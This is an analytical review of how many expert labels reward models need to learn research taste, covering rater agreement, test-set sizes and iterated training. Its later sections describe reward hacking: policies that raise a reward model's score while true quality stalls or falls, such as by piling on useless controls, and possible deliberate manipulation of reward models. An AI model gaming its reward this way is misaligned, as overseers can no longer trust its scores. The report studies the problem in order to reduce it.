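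The reward models may have scored well partly because they learned to recognize which language model wrote each idea. The five ideas for every request came from five different models, ranging from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.6 Sol. The interface hid the source from the researchers, but a reward model can pick up a language model's habits from the text. If a researcher usually preferred the strongest model's ideas, a reward model could score well just by recognizing that model's style. To keep style out of the reward during policy training, Gu and colleagues had another model rewrite each idea in neutral wording before scoring it. This protects the policy's training but doesn't show how much of the 77% came from style.

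Three language models also rated the same 2,000 ideas. Reward models trained on the ratings of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each predicted 92% of their own rater's choices. These results aren't directly comparable with those of the researchers' models, because the AI raters gave seven detailed scores per idea and their reward models also read the literature review. Still, 2,000 ideas were enough to reproduce a consistent rater closely, so the researchers' models may be limited more by inconsistency in the researchers' ratings than by the number of ratings.

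The AI raters were consistent, but they were not good stand-ins for the researchers. Models trained on their ratings predicted 54% to 67% of PhD 1's choices and 46% to 62% of PhD 2's.

Each researcher's own model did better on that researcher's ratings than the other's model did, by 1.9 points for PhD 1 and 5.3 points for PhD 2. For a gap of 9 points between two of the AI-trained models, Gu and colleagues computed a 95% interval of 5.6 to 12.5 points on the same 80 test requests. If the uncertainty for the human-trained models is similar, the 1.9-point gap could be chance and the 5.3-point gap is probably real, which leaves some evidence of individual taste, but only from one person.

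### Did the policies write better ideas?

Gu and colleagues used each reward model to train a policy from Qwen3-8B. They then showed the researcher pairs of ideas, one from that policy and one from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with the sources hidden. PhD 1 preferred the policy's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and PhD 2 in 17 of 30.

| Researcher | Wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
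| PhD 1 | 19 of 30 | 63% | 46% to 78% |
| PhD 2 | 17 of 30 | 57% | 39% to 73% |
| Both together | 36 of 60 | 60% | 47% to 71% |

All three intervals (computed here by Wilson's method, a standard one for small samples) include 50%. A fair coin would land heads at least 19 times in 30 tosses about one time in ten. The policies could be clearly better than GPT-4.1 or no better, but they are unlikely to be much worse. If the true win rate were 60%, a test would need about 190 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%. Two researchers could judge that many, but evaluating the policy can still add noticeably to the number of expert judgments needed to train the reward model.

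Beating GPT-4.1 also wouldn't show that the researchers' ratings were responsible, because the policy's reward included penalties from an AI judge that checked each idea for faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. Gu and colleagues tested the reward model and the penalties separately on the policy trained to suit GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the AI raters, with Terra choosing between ideas. The full version won 51 of 76 comparisons (67%, with an interval of 56% to 77%) against a version trained without the reward model, and 69 of 76 against a version trained without the penalties. The reward model therefore helped, but the AI judge, which needed no labels from the researchers, helped more. Without the judge, the policy probably found ways to raise its score from the reward model that Terra disliked. Nobody ran these tests with the two PhD researchers, so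 it isn't known whether their ratings helped in the same way.

### Fifteen comparisons per researcher

*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the fewest labels, with 15 comparisons from each of seven quantum-algorithm researchers. Fifteen comparisons are too few to train a 14-billion-parameter network, but they were enough here because the model had very little left to learn from each researcher's labels.

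A language model with fixed weights first scores each proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These scores are the same for everyone. A researcher's taste is then a set of weights on the six criteria, plus a few conditional rules. To predict a choice between A and B, the method computes

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ + adjustments from rules

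where each x is A's score on one criterion minus B's, and each w is the weight the researcher gives that criterion. If U is positive, the prediction is A. Suppose A is two points more novel and B is three points more general, with no other differences. A researcher with a weight of 0.6 on novelty and 0.2 on generality gets U = 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 and picks A. Swap the weights and U = 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4, so this researcher picks B.

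The starting weights and rules, which Fan and colleagues call a population-level prior, are learned from what happened after proposals were made. During training, a "teacher" model uses this later evidence, such as follow-up work or the field's reception of a proposal, to identify why the proposal-stage predictions were wrong. It then rewrites the scoring instructions, rules and notes that the predicting model uses. A revision is kept only if it doesn't reveal the later outcome and it improves predictions on held-out cases. When predicting a researcher's choice, the method uses no information from after the proposal.

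The method starts from a prior that supplies the criteria, initial weights and general rules, so before a researcher has made any comparisons, it predicts that they will choose as the field would. Each of the 15 comparisons then shifts the weights away from that starting point. The method adds a personal rule only if the rule improves predictions of comparisons left out of the fitting, without spoiling any that were already correct.

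Fan and colleagues report that this was enough to capture different tastes, including cases where researchers preferred opposite proposals in the same pair. Personal rules captured disagreements that changing the weights alone missed. In an interactive test, users engaged more with proposals that the personalized ranking put higher. These findings are encouraging, but 15 comparisons per person are too few to measure accuracy well. Each one changes measured accuracy by nearly seven percentage points, and at a true accuracy of 75% the standard error would be 11 points.

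It is also unclear how well the method would transfer to alignment. Fan and colleagues have shown that a prior can be built where records are thin, since quantum research has few public reviews. But a prior built from hindsight needs past proposals whose value is now clear, and these will probably be scarce in alignment, which Carlsmith observes is young and has few examples of good work. A prior could also carry the field's shared mistakes into every personal model, and 15 comparisons would be unlikely to remove them.

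### Expert votes on computer-science ideas

In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out to rank AI systems by the research ideas they write. They recruited 105 computer scientists, from PhD students to faculty and industry researchers, and collected over 6,000 pairwise votes. Each system wrote a proposal from the titles and abstracts of the references in a published paper. The scientists compared two proposals written from the same references and chose A, B, a tie or "both bad" on five scales, including overall quality.

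At least two researchers voted on 3,888 of the comparisons, and they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, counting ties as half a vote for each side. They agreed on feasibility 53.8% of the time. Even so, when Chen, Zhao and colleagues removed half of the researchers at random, the new ranking of the systems had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full one. Each of the 24 systems (14 language models and five research agents, each agent in two versions) took part in about 500 votes, so individual disagreements mostly averaged out. A reward model's task is harder because it has to tell apart two ideas from the same policy, and a typical idea in its training data will have one or two votes.

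The votes were used to test 14 AI judges, not to train any. Most scored below 70% on a measure called soft accuracy, and the best reached 72.56% on overall quality. They did worst on feasibility, where an idea can sound plausible and still have a weak method. The 72.56% and the researchers' 56.8% are different statistics, so they don't show that an AI judge predicts an expert better than another expert would.

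### Expert preferences on AI safety proposals

Only one of these datasets contains expert preferences on alignment research itself. *TASTE* (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation; Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark of paired proposals for empirical AI safety research. Ten researchers from MATS, a research fellowship, and Constellation, a research center, judged the pairs. They had six months to four years of experience in the field.

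The process started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship program. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what question each might have answered, then wrote 135 new proposals for a final set of 45 questions. One question was what research would help when defenses against malicious instructions hold up in tests but fail after deployment. Four researchers scored the three proposals for each question from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

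Before the discussions, researchers agreed with people outside their own pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, agreement across all comparisons was 49%. It rose only for judgments that researchers made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and those made up 65 of the 353 comparisons. Requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores raised it to 83%, but left fewer than 20 comparisons about the same question.

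Baig and colleagues got more pairs by also pairing proposals written for different questions. They kept a pair only if one researcher had scored both proposals with strong confidence and at least two points apart, and they used no proposal more than ten times. From 540 initial ratings (four for each proposal), this produced 92 pairs reliable enough for a benchmark, drawn from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores supported the recorded preference an estimated 77% of the time. A reward model could learn something from the discarded judgments, but a project that expects to rely on every alignment expert's rating will overestimate how many dependable labels it has.

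In recordings of the discussions, about 37% of disagreements came from misreading a proposal, confusing text, unclear rules about how far a proposal should answer the question, or not knowing of earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would generalize, and 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. More careful labeling could remove much of the first group but would not remove the other two. For those, a reward model would have to either average the opposing views or copy one side.

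The time limit may have made things worse. The researchers had only 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals on their own, or six minutes each, and a reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that they had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Nineteen recent models did badly on the benchmark, with accuracies from about 41% to 60%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses has a standard error of about five points, and the best of 19 independent guessers would be expected to score about 60%, so Fable 5's top score is weak evidence of skill by itself. Its improvement when allowed to reason for longer is better evidence. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when comparing two proposals and from 46% to 58% when scoring one at a time, and no other model improved in both formats.

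One reason for the low scores is that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but the test had only 18 pairs, so the gain was about three more correct answers. Another possible reason is that a single system wrote all the proposals. In *Ideation Arena* and in the data from Gu and colleagues, proposals came from models of very different strength, so a judge could do fairly well by recognizing the stronger model. That clue is missing here and would also be missing when a reward model compares several ideas from one policy.

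Baig and colleagues did not train a model on the labels. The closest they came was putting some of the researchers' preferences into the models' prompts as examples, which helped some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Claude Opus 5. The models' written justifications suggest that the models often used crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. In the summary on Anthropic's research blog, Baig and colleagues attribute the benchmark's 77% agreement to the discussions and the confidence filter, both methods for collecting better labels. *TASTE* is too small to train on, but they propose using it as a held-out test for future training methods.

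### What the direct evidence covers

In all five projects, the experts judged the text of a hypothesis, an idea or a proposal, with no results attached. None of the projects trained a reward model on finished research, in alignment or any other field. The two largest sources of training labels used short ideas and hypotheses, which take much less reading than a full proposal.

Within those limits, the evidence reduces the minimum number of labels a first model might need. About 1,600 ratings were enough to predict one researcher's preferences among ideas with 77% to 80% accuracy, at least when the ideas came from models of varying strength. In biology, a model of the whole field's judgment reached 62% to 69% accuracy with fewer than 15,000 pairs. Both results were measured on ideas, so applying them to alignment proposals is an extrapolation, and probably an optimistic one, since the alignment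 researchers' first judgments matched only 53% of the time.

| Project | Labels | Raters | What they judged | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bao and colleagues | 25,139 rating sets, giving at most 14,880 training pairs | 5,259 scientists | Short hypotheses on the rater's own topic | Trained model 62% to 69% in biology |
| Gu and colleagues | 2,000 ratings per researcher, 1,600 of them for training | 2 PhD researchers | Research ideas | Trained models 77% and 80%, and about 75% on the other researcher |
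| Fan and colleagues | 15 comparisons per researcher, plus a prior | 7 quantum-algorithm researchers | Research proposals | Fitted model captured opposite choices on the same pairs |
| *Ideation Arena* | Over 6,000 votes, for testing only | 105 computer scientists | Research proposals | Best AI judge 73% (soft accuracy) |
| *TASTE* | 92 pairs, for testing only | 10 AI safety researchers | AI safety proposals | Best AI model 60%, researchers an estimated 77% |

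## How expert disagreement raises the number of labels

Labelers on the Reddit summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time, conference reviewers 61%, and the alignment researchers in *TASTE* only 53% before they talked. A planner who uses one group's label count to budget for another has to correct for the difference in agreement, and can calculate the size of the correction from the statistics behind the Bradley-Terry model.

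### How quickly the error shrinks

Suppose experts make n comparisons among d proposals, and each proposal has its own score to estimate. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how small the error can get. Averaged over the compared pairs, the squared error in the score differences is proportional to

σ² × d ÷ n

where σ measures how noisy the comparisons are. The typical error is the square root of this, so it shrinks with √(d ÷ n). Halving it takes four times as many labels, and scoring twice as many proposals equally well takes twice as many. Their upper and lower bounds differ only by constant factors, so no cleverer way of fitting the scores would change the rule.

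The same scaling holds for numerical ratings, so the choice between ratings and comparisons should depend on which of them experts give with less noise. A chain of comparisons also has to link all the proposals. If one group compares only interpretability proposals and another only monitoring proposals, no number of labels will put both sets on one scale.

A reward model does not estimate a separate score for each proposal. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat the pretrained language model as a fixed function that turns any text into a list of d numbers, or features. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the labels only have to determine the weights. With probability 1 − δ, the error in the weights is at most

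C × √((d + log(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ n)

where C is a constant. Here d is the number of features, so it stays the same however many proposals the model has to score. Pretraining has already taught the network to read, and the labels pay only for the weights. The method of Fan and colleagues is an extreme case, with six criteria and therefore a d of about six, which is why 15 comparisons could move a researcher's weights at all.

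This formula can't produce a label count, because Zhu and colleagues leave C unspecified. They also hold the features fixed, while developers usually retrain the whole network on the labels. The nominal value of d is misleading too. Language models of the size that Gu and colleagues used represent a text with several thousand numbers. With d at 5,000 and 1,600 labels, √(d ÷ n) is about 1.8, which is too large to guarantee any accuracy, yet their models reached 77% and 80%. Training evidently had to determine far fewer than 5,000 values from the labels, but nobody can tell how many by examining the network in advance. The formula does give ratios, such as four times the labels for half the error.

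Even the ratios fit the data only loosely. If each doubling of the labels cut the error by the same proportion, the gains in accuracy would get smaller as labels were added. Stiennon and colleagues instead found a steady gain of about 1.1 percentage points per doubling over three doublings, perhaps because their networks were still learning new features.

Zhu and colleagues also show that, given enough data, fitting a whole ranking at once uses the data more efficiently than splitting the ranking into pairs, which supports Gu and colleagues' choice to train on all five ideas together. But accurate weights don't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which a policy that always picks the highest-scoring output falls at least 0.1 short of the best possible reward on average, however many labels there are. An output that hardly appears in the data can get a high score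 by luck, and the policy will then choose it. Lowering the scores of poorly covered outputs restores the √(d ÷ n) rate.

### What a wrong label costs

Noise enters the formula through σ, which nobody observes directly. Rater agreement is easier to measure, and under simple assumptions it gives the cost of noise. Suppose one output in every pair is truly better, and each expert independently picks the wrong one with probability e. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

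a = (1 − e)² + e²

which rearranges to 2a − 1 = (1 − 2e)².

If experts never erred, the better output would win every comparison, 50 percentage points above an even split. With errors it wins a share 1 − e of the time, and its lead over an even split shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. Random scatter in a share falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so a lead half as large takes four times as many labels to detect. The number of labels therefore grows by

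1 ÷ (1 − 2e)² = 1 ÷ (2a − 1)

| Rater agreement | Where it occurred | Error rate per expert | Labels needed, against error-free experts | Best possible match with one expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 73% | InstructGPT's annotators | 16% | 2.2 times | 84% |
| 61% | Conference reviewers | 27% | 4.5 times | 73% |
| 57% | *Ideation Arena* | 32% | 7.4 times | 68% |
| 53% | *TASTE*, before discussion | 38% | 17 times | 62% |

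The agreement rates are measured, and the columns to their right are calculated from the assumptions. The number of labels needed rises steeply as agreement approaches 50%. The formula gives no answer for the 49% agreement that *TASTE* recorded after the discussions, because 2a − 1 is negative.

The earlier counts already include the effect of real labelers' mistakes, so multiplying them by these factors would count those mistakes twice. The correction is instead the ratio between two groups' factors. Moving from the Reddit labelers' 72% agreement to reviewers' 61% multiplies the labels needed by 0.44 ÷ 0.22, or 2. By extrapolation, the 10,790 comparisons behind Stiennon and colleagues' first reward model would become about 22,000 at 61% and about 79,000 at *TASTE*'s 53%. The counts from Gu and colleagues and from Bao and colleagues need no such correction unless alignment researchers agree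 less than the scientists who supplied those labels.

Swapping 30% of the labels should multiply the number needed by about six, yet Shen and colleagues found that preference datasets tolerate noise well. At least one of their datasets was largely redundant, which probably offset the effect of the noise. A dataset of a few thousand expert labels would not have that redundancy.

### How accurate a perfect model would look

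The last column of the table gives the accuracy ceiling. A model that always picked the better output would still disagree with an expert whenever the expert was wrong. When two experts agree 61% of the time, each is right 73% of the time, so a perfect model would match a new expert only about 73% of the time.

Mediocre measured accuracies therefore understate how often a model picks the better output. If the model picks the truly better output with probability t and the expert label is wrong with probability e, its measured accuracy is t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e. At an error rate of 27%, a measured accuracy of 65% means that the model picks the better output about 82% of the time. A measured 69%, the best figure in Bao and colleagues' biology results, means about 90%. These estimates apply an agreement rate from conference reviewers to scientists judging hypotheses about their own papers. If those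 scientists would agree more often than reviewers, the ceiling on measured accuracy is higher and the model is further from it.

The reward models of Gu and colleagues could score above this ceiling because each predicted the preferences of a single researcher, and a model can learn one person's stable preferences even if nobody else shares them.

### Two committees, the same papers

The best evidence on how much researchers agree about finished work comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. It has twice sent a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reanalyzes the 2014 experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as program chairs. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%), and each would have accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted.

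*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the larger 2021 repeat of the experiment, in which the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%, so reviewing removed about a third of the disagreement expected by chance. As before, about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. Several reviewers and a senior researcher who oversaw them produced each decision, whereas a preference label usually records one person's opinion.

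Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, names 2014 and 2021 as the only direct measurements. Huang fitted a model to 134,912 public reviews from ICLR, another large conference, and simulated a second committee for every decided paper from 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over the years. Those figures are probably a little low. When Huang matched the simulation to the number of reviewers and the acceptance rate at NeurIPS 2021, still using ICLR reviews, it gave 21.9% disagreement. The experiment there had measured 26.6% (both figures leave out withdrawn papers).

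*APRES* (2026), which presents an AI system for revising and evaluating papers, used the NeurIPS design with language models as the committees and found their decisions significantly more consistent than people's. By the formula above, a reward model needs fewer labels when they are consistent. But Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by counting their references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. They also warn against removing the subjective part of reviewing, because when mistakes are inevitable, varied ones may be better than a bias that always affects the same kind of paper.

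### Close calls

The noise formula assumes that experts err equally often on every pair, but the NeurIPS data contradict this. In 2021 senior reviewers marked which of their recommendations could have gone the other way. If a borderline verdict counts as agreeing with the adjacent verdict, the rate of disagreement drops from 23% to 16%, so nearly a third of the disagreements were over papers that one committee had found hard to place. Close calls don't explain all the disagreement, since on 24 papers the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite verdicts.

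Cortes and Lawrence's analysis allows a more realistic calculation. They split each review score into a part that all reviewers of the paper share, a part that reflects how strict the reviewer is, and a part that is one reviewer's opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Without strictness, which cancels when one person compares two papers, about half of the remaining variation is shared. If ρ is that shared fraction and the scores follow a normal distribution, then two reviewers agree on a pair with probability

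a = ½ + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π

and a perfect model matches one reviewer with probability ½ + arcsin(√ρ) ÷ π. Errors now happen mostly where the two papers are close.

| Estimate of the shared fraction | ρ | Implied agreement on a pair | Accuracy ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cortes and Lawrence, NeurIPS 2014 | 0.50 | 67% | 75% |
| Arbuzov and colleagues, NeurIPS 2014 | 0.29 | 59% | 68% |
| Huang, ICLR 2017 to 2025 | 0.38 to 0.58 | 62% to 70% | 71% to 78% |

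The estimate in the middle row comes from *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026), which simulated conference reviewing and put the variance of the noise in one review at 2.45 times the variance in quality. It is probably more realistic than Cortes and Lawrence's. Averaging three reviews cancels much of the noise, so their shared fraction of 0.50 in single reviews should have produced a correlation of about 0.75 between the two committees' average scores. The observed correlation was 0.55, which they call consistent with 0.50. Arbuzov and colleagues chose their value to reproduce the 0.55. Huang suggests that such gaps may arise because reviewers of the same paper move toward one another in discussion, which makes a committee's common opinion look like the paper's quality.

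All three estimates bracket or come close to the 61% agreement that Bao and colleagues measured between reviewers. Differences in reviewers' strictness explain little of the disagreement, since removing them in the proportions that Cortes and Lawrence found would raise agreement to only about 62%.

Closeness lowers the ceiling at 61% agreement from 73% to about 70%. It also increases the number of extra labels that disagreement requires, because a close pair gives the model little information however often experts judge it. Under the normal model, moving from the Reddit labelers' agreement to 61% takes roughly 2.6 times as many labels, compared with 2 times under a constant error rate. Two to three times as many is a fair range for planning. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) derives a label requirement for getting every pair in a collection right. Its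 main term depends on the score gap in the hardest pair, and halving all the gaps would make that term about four times as large.

Agreement therefore depends on the outputs as well as the experts. If the ideas from one policy differed half as much in quality as conference submissions do, Cortes and Lawrence's variances imply that agreement between the same reviewers would fall from 67% to 56%. A similar effect may have lowered the figures in *TASTE*, where one model wrote all the proposals. NeurIPS committees also disagreed about the best papers. In 2021 they chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, with only three in common. Cortes and Lawrence found that review scores correlated significantly with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. Reviewers seem better at spotting weak work than at ranking strong work, so labels will probably become noisier as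 a policy improves.

Close pairs do have one advantage. When experts split 60 to 40 on one pair and 90 to 10 on another, the votes show how far apart the outputs are. If a hundred proposals were each compared many times with one benchmark proposal and never with each other, their win rates would be enough to rank all hundred under Bradley-Terry. If experts instead erred at a constant rate, every proposal better than the benchmark would beat it equally often, and the data would show only whether each proposal was better or worse than the benchmark. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) proves more generally that with constant error rates, some choices of pairs leave an error that no number of labels removes.

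### Disagreement that is not error

The noise formula treats every disagreement as a mistake, but some disagreements come from differences in what people value, and more labels won't average those away. In 2021 the NeurIPS chairs asked co-authors to rank their joint papers by scientific contribution, and the co-authors disagreed about a third of the time. Misreading can't explain much of that, since few people know a paper better than its authors. In *TASTE*, about a fifth of the disagreements also came from differences in values.

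Suppose 60% of a field's experts would always choose proposal A because it addresses an important problem, and 40% would always choose B because it is more likely to work. Neither group is making a mistake, but two random experts agree only 52% of the time, so the formula gives an error rate of 40% and a multiplier of 25. A planner who followed it would buy 25 times as many labels, but the extra labels would only give a more precise estimate of the split, and the policy would still learn to follow the majority's taste.

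If the same two groups of experts consistently disagreed, training a separate reward model for each would take fewer labels, because labels within a group would rarely conflict. This requires recording who gave each label. The project could also show some experts the same pairs again after a few weeks to measure how much of the disagreement is stable. An expert who repeats nearly all of their own choices but matches colleagues only 61% of the time has stable opinions that others don't share, and relabeling by a larger panel won't change them.

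### Three labels on one pair, or three new pairs

When collecting training data, it is usually better to label new pairs than to get several opinions on each pair, as conferences do with papers. With an error rate of 27%, the majority of three experts is right about 83% of the time, compared with 73% for one expert. By the same formula, a majority label is worth 1.9 single labels but takes three to produce, so using the three labels on different pairs gives the model about 1.6 times as much information. At 73% agreement between experts, the advantage of new pairs rises to about 1.9 times. If a pair does get three votes, keeping them separate in the training data recovers part of the loss.

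A conference needs a reliable verdict on every paper, so it has to collect several reviews of each. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, a paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% gets accepted 74% of the time with three reviews and 90% with eight, which takes nearly three times the reviewing hours. A reward model doesn't need a reliable verdict on any particular pair, because the errors on different pairs partly cancel as the network fits them all. New pairs are also a better use of expert time, because a second expert labeling an old pair has to read both outputs from the beginning. The exception is a new pair that would require the expert to learn an unfamiliar literature.

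Repeated labels are more useful for testing than for training, but single labels are still more efficient if the only purpose is to find out which model is better. At 61% agreement, a test set with three labels per pair needs about half as many pairs as one with single labels, but about 40% more labels in total. Repeated test labels make sense when good pairs are scarce, as they were in *TASTE*.

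Every project needs some pairs with two independent labels to estimate the agreement rate and the ceiling. A precise estimate takes many such pairs. If 200 pairs show 61% agreement, the 95% interval runs from about 54% to 68%, which corresponds to multipliers from 12 down to 3. With 1,000 pairs at the same agreement rate, the interval is 58% to 64%, and the multiplier is between about 6 and 4. These pairs can come from the test set, where the second label also makes the standard for judging the model more reliable.

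### How many test pairs

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on N independent pairs is √(p(1 − p) ÷ N). At 65% accuracy, 400 pairs give a standard error of 2.4 points and a 95% interval of about 5 points on either side. That is enough to show that the model beats guessing, but not that it beats 61%, the rate at which one reviewer predicts another. A test on 400 pairs would show that a model with a true accuracy of 65% beats 61% only a little more than one time in three.

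Detecting the difference with 80% power, meaning that the test would succeed four times out of five, takes

N = (1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35))² ÷ 0.04² ≈ 1,150 pairs

where 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false positive and 0.84 sets the power. The required number depends on the square of the gap, so a model with a true accuracy of 63% would need about four times as many pairs. At these sizes the test set can cost nearly as much as training, given that Gu and colleagues trained each of their models on 1,600 ratings.

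Comparing two reward models on the same pairs can take fewer pairs than their accuracies suggest, because pairs on which the models make the same choice don't affect the gap in accuracy. If the models differ on one pair in five, about 1,000 pairs will detect a four-point gap. Using a separate test set for each model would take about 2,300 pairs per set.

These figures hold for independent pairs. Pairs drawn from the same research request are not independent, because an unusual request can make a model look good or bad on all the ideas for that request. If we assume that results on ten pairs from the same request correlate at 0.1, 400 pairs carry about as much information as 210 independent ones, and the test that needed 1,150 pairs needs nearly 2,200. Spreading the pairs over more requests avoids this.

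## Why training needs further rounds of labels

A test set measures a reward model's accuracy on outputs like those experts have labeled, but training the policy changes its outputs. Experts usually begin by labeling outputs from the starting policy. As training makes high-scoring outputs more common, most of what the policy writes is soon of kinds that were rare or absent among the labeled outputs, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

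Suppose that among the first few thousand proposals, the ones with more control experiments were usually better. The reward model will learn to score proposals higher for having more controls, and the policy will add a tenth and then a twentieth, well past the point where an expert would see any benefit. The labels on the old proposals remain correct but are a poor guide to these new ones. The reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

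### How far one reward model can take a policy

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of the policy's answers at every stage of training, which would take an enormous number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead of people. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels, optimised a policy against each one, and recorded the gold model's score during the optimisation.

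They measured how far the policy had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of its outputs have changed, and used the square root of it as the distance d. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the curve

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

where α sets how fast quality rises at first and β how fast the gains wear off. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance the whole gain has gone. With invented values of 0.6 for α and 0.2 for β, the true reward peaks at 1.48 when d is 7.4, falls to 0.91 at twice that distance and reaches zero at 20.1. The reward model's own score rises throughout.

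Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to outputs unlike any in the training data. They show that random errors in the reward model can't explain it. If the score were true quality plus well-behaved noise, a fixed share of the optimisation would be wasted on the noise, but quality would never go down. Larger reward models lowered β and left α almost unchanged, and more labels raised the true reward. A larger policy started out better but peaked at almost the same distance. Their policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

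*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, trace the problem to errors among the highest-scoring outputs, which training pushes the policy toward. Average accuracy can therefore mislead, because a reward model could be right about 75% of all pairs and still be close to guessing on the pairs that matter most late in training.

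### The 2,000-comparison floor

Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did hardly better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the true reward, but four times as much new data helped substantially.

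The threshold of 2,000 labels may be specific to that experiment. Larger models did not cross it much earlier than small ones, which Gao and colleagues say contradicts other results inside OpenAI. The gold model never contradicted itself, so the 2,000 labels were error-free. At the 61% agreement of conference reviewers, the noise formula would multiply that number by 4.5, to about 9,000. However, the networks in the experiment were from the GPT-3 generation, and Gu, Lin and colleagues' newer models learned well from 1,600 ratings, or at most 3,200 comparisons. A planner can reasonably treat a few thousand comparisons as the minimum for a first round, and should plot a learning curve early to see whether the model has started to learn.

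### Picking the best of several outputs

Reinforcement learning is the demanding way to use a reward model. A developer can instead leave the policy alone, have it write n outputs for each request, and keep the one with the highest score. The distance this covers depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

Choosing the best of 16 outputs gives a KL divergence of 1.8 nats from the original model, and even choosing the best of 60,000, as Gao and colleagues did, gives only 10. Reinforcement learning runs often go past 100. These distances aren't strictly comparable, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model for the same amount of optimisation. When they plotted true reward against the reward model's score instead, the two methods looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

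Unlike training, choosing among 16 outputs can only return something the starting policy already writes, so the original labels stay relevant. Under the normal model used earlier for reviewers, a reward model that picks the truly better of two outputs 70% of the time has a correlation of 0.59 with true quality. A perfect judge's pick from 16 outputs would be 1.77 standard deviations above average. This reward model's pick would be 0.59 times that, or 1.04 standard deviations above average, which is about the 85th percentile of the policy's work. A single batch of labels could be enough for that, though it requires writing 16 proposals for every one used.

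Reinforcement learning can train the policy to write much better proposals than it would have otherwise, and then one proposal per request is enough. But the reward model has to accurately score outputs that did not exist when the experts labeled. For a project with few expert hours, the sensible first use of the reward model is to choose the best of several proposals. The experts' opinions of the chosen proposals will show whether the reward model is accurate enough for reinforcement learning.

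### What further rounds add

In a second round, experts label outputs from the current policy, the developers train a new reward model, and the policy trains again. Gao and colleagues worked out what k rounds should achieve if each covers an equal share of the distance and α and β stay the same:

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d + β ln k)

The gain from k rounds over a single round is β × d × ln k. In the invented example, at a distance of 14.8, the true reward is 0.91 after one round, 2.96 after two, 4.15 after three and 5.0 after four. Each extra round adds less than the one before. Under the formula, the gain grows without limit as k increases, which can't be right, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the steps became too small. Extra rounds also don't reduce the losses that α captures, such as those from ordinary noise in the reward model.

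In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested experimentally what Gao and colleagues had only calculated. They trained small models for four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter model in place of the labelers and 1,000 new comparisons per round. In the first round, true reward collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at that divergence and beyond. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

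They also found that training each reward model on all the labels so far worked best. Training on only the newest 1,000, or on a mixed sample of 1,000, was worse but still far better than a single round. These training sets were the same size as the single round's, so the gain must have come from fresher outputs. Using all the labels added the benefit of more data, so a project should keep its old labels even though they lose value.

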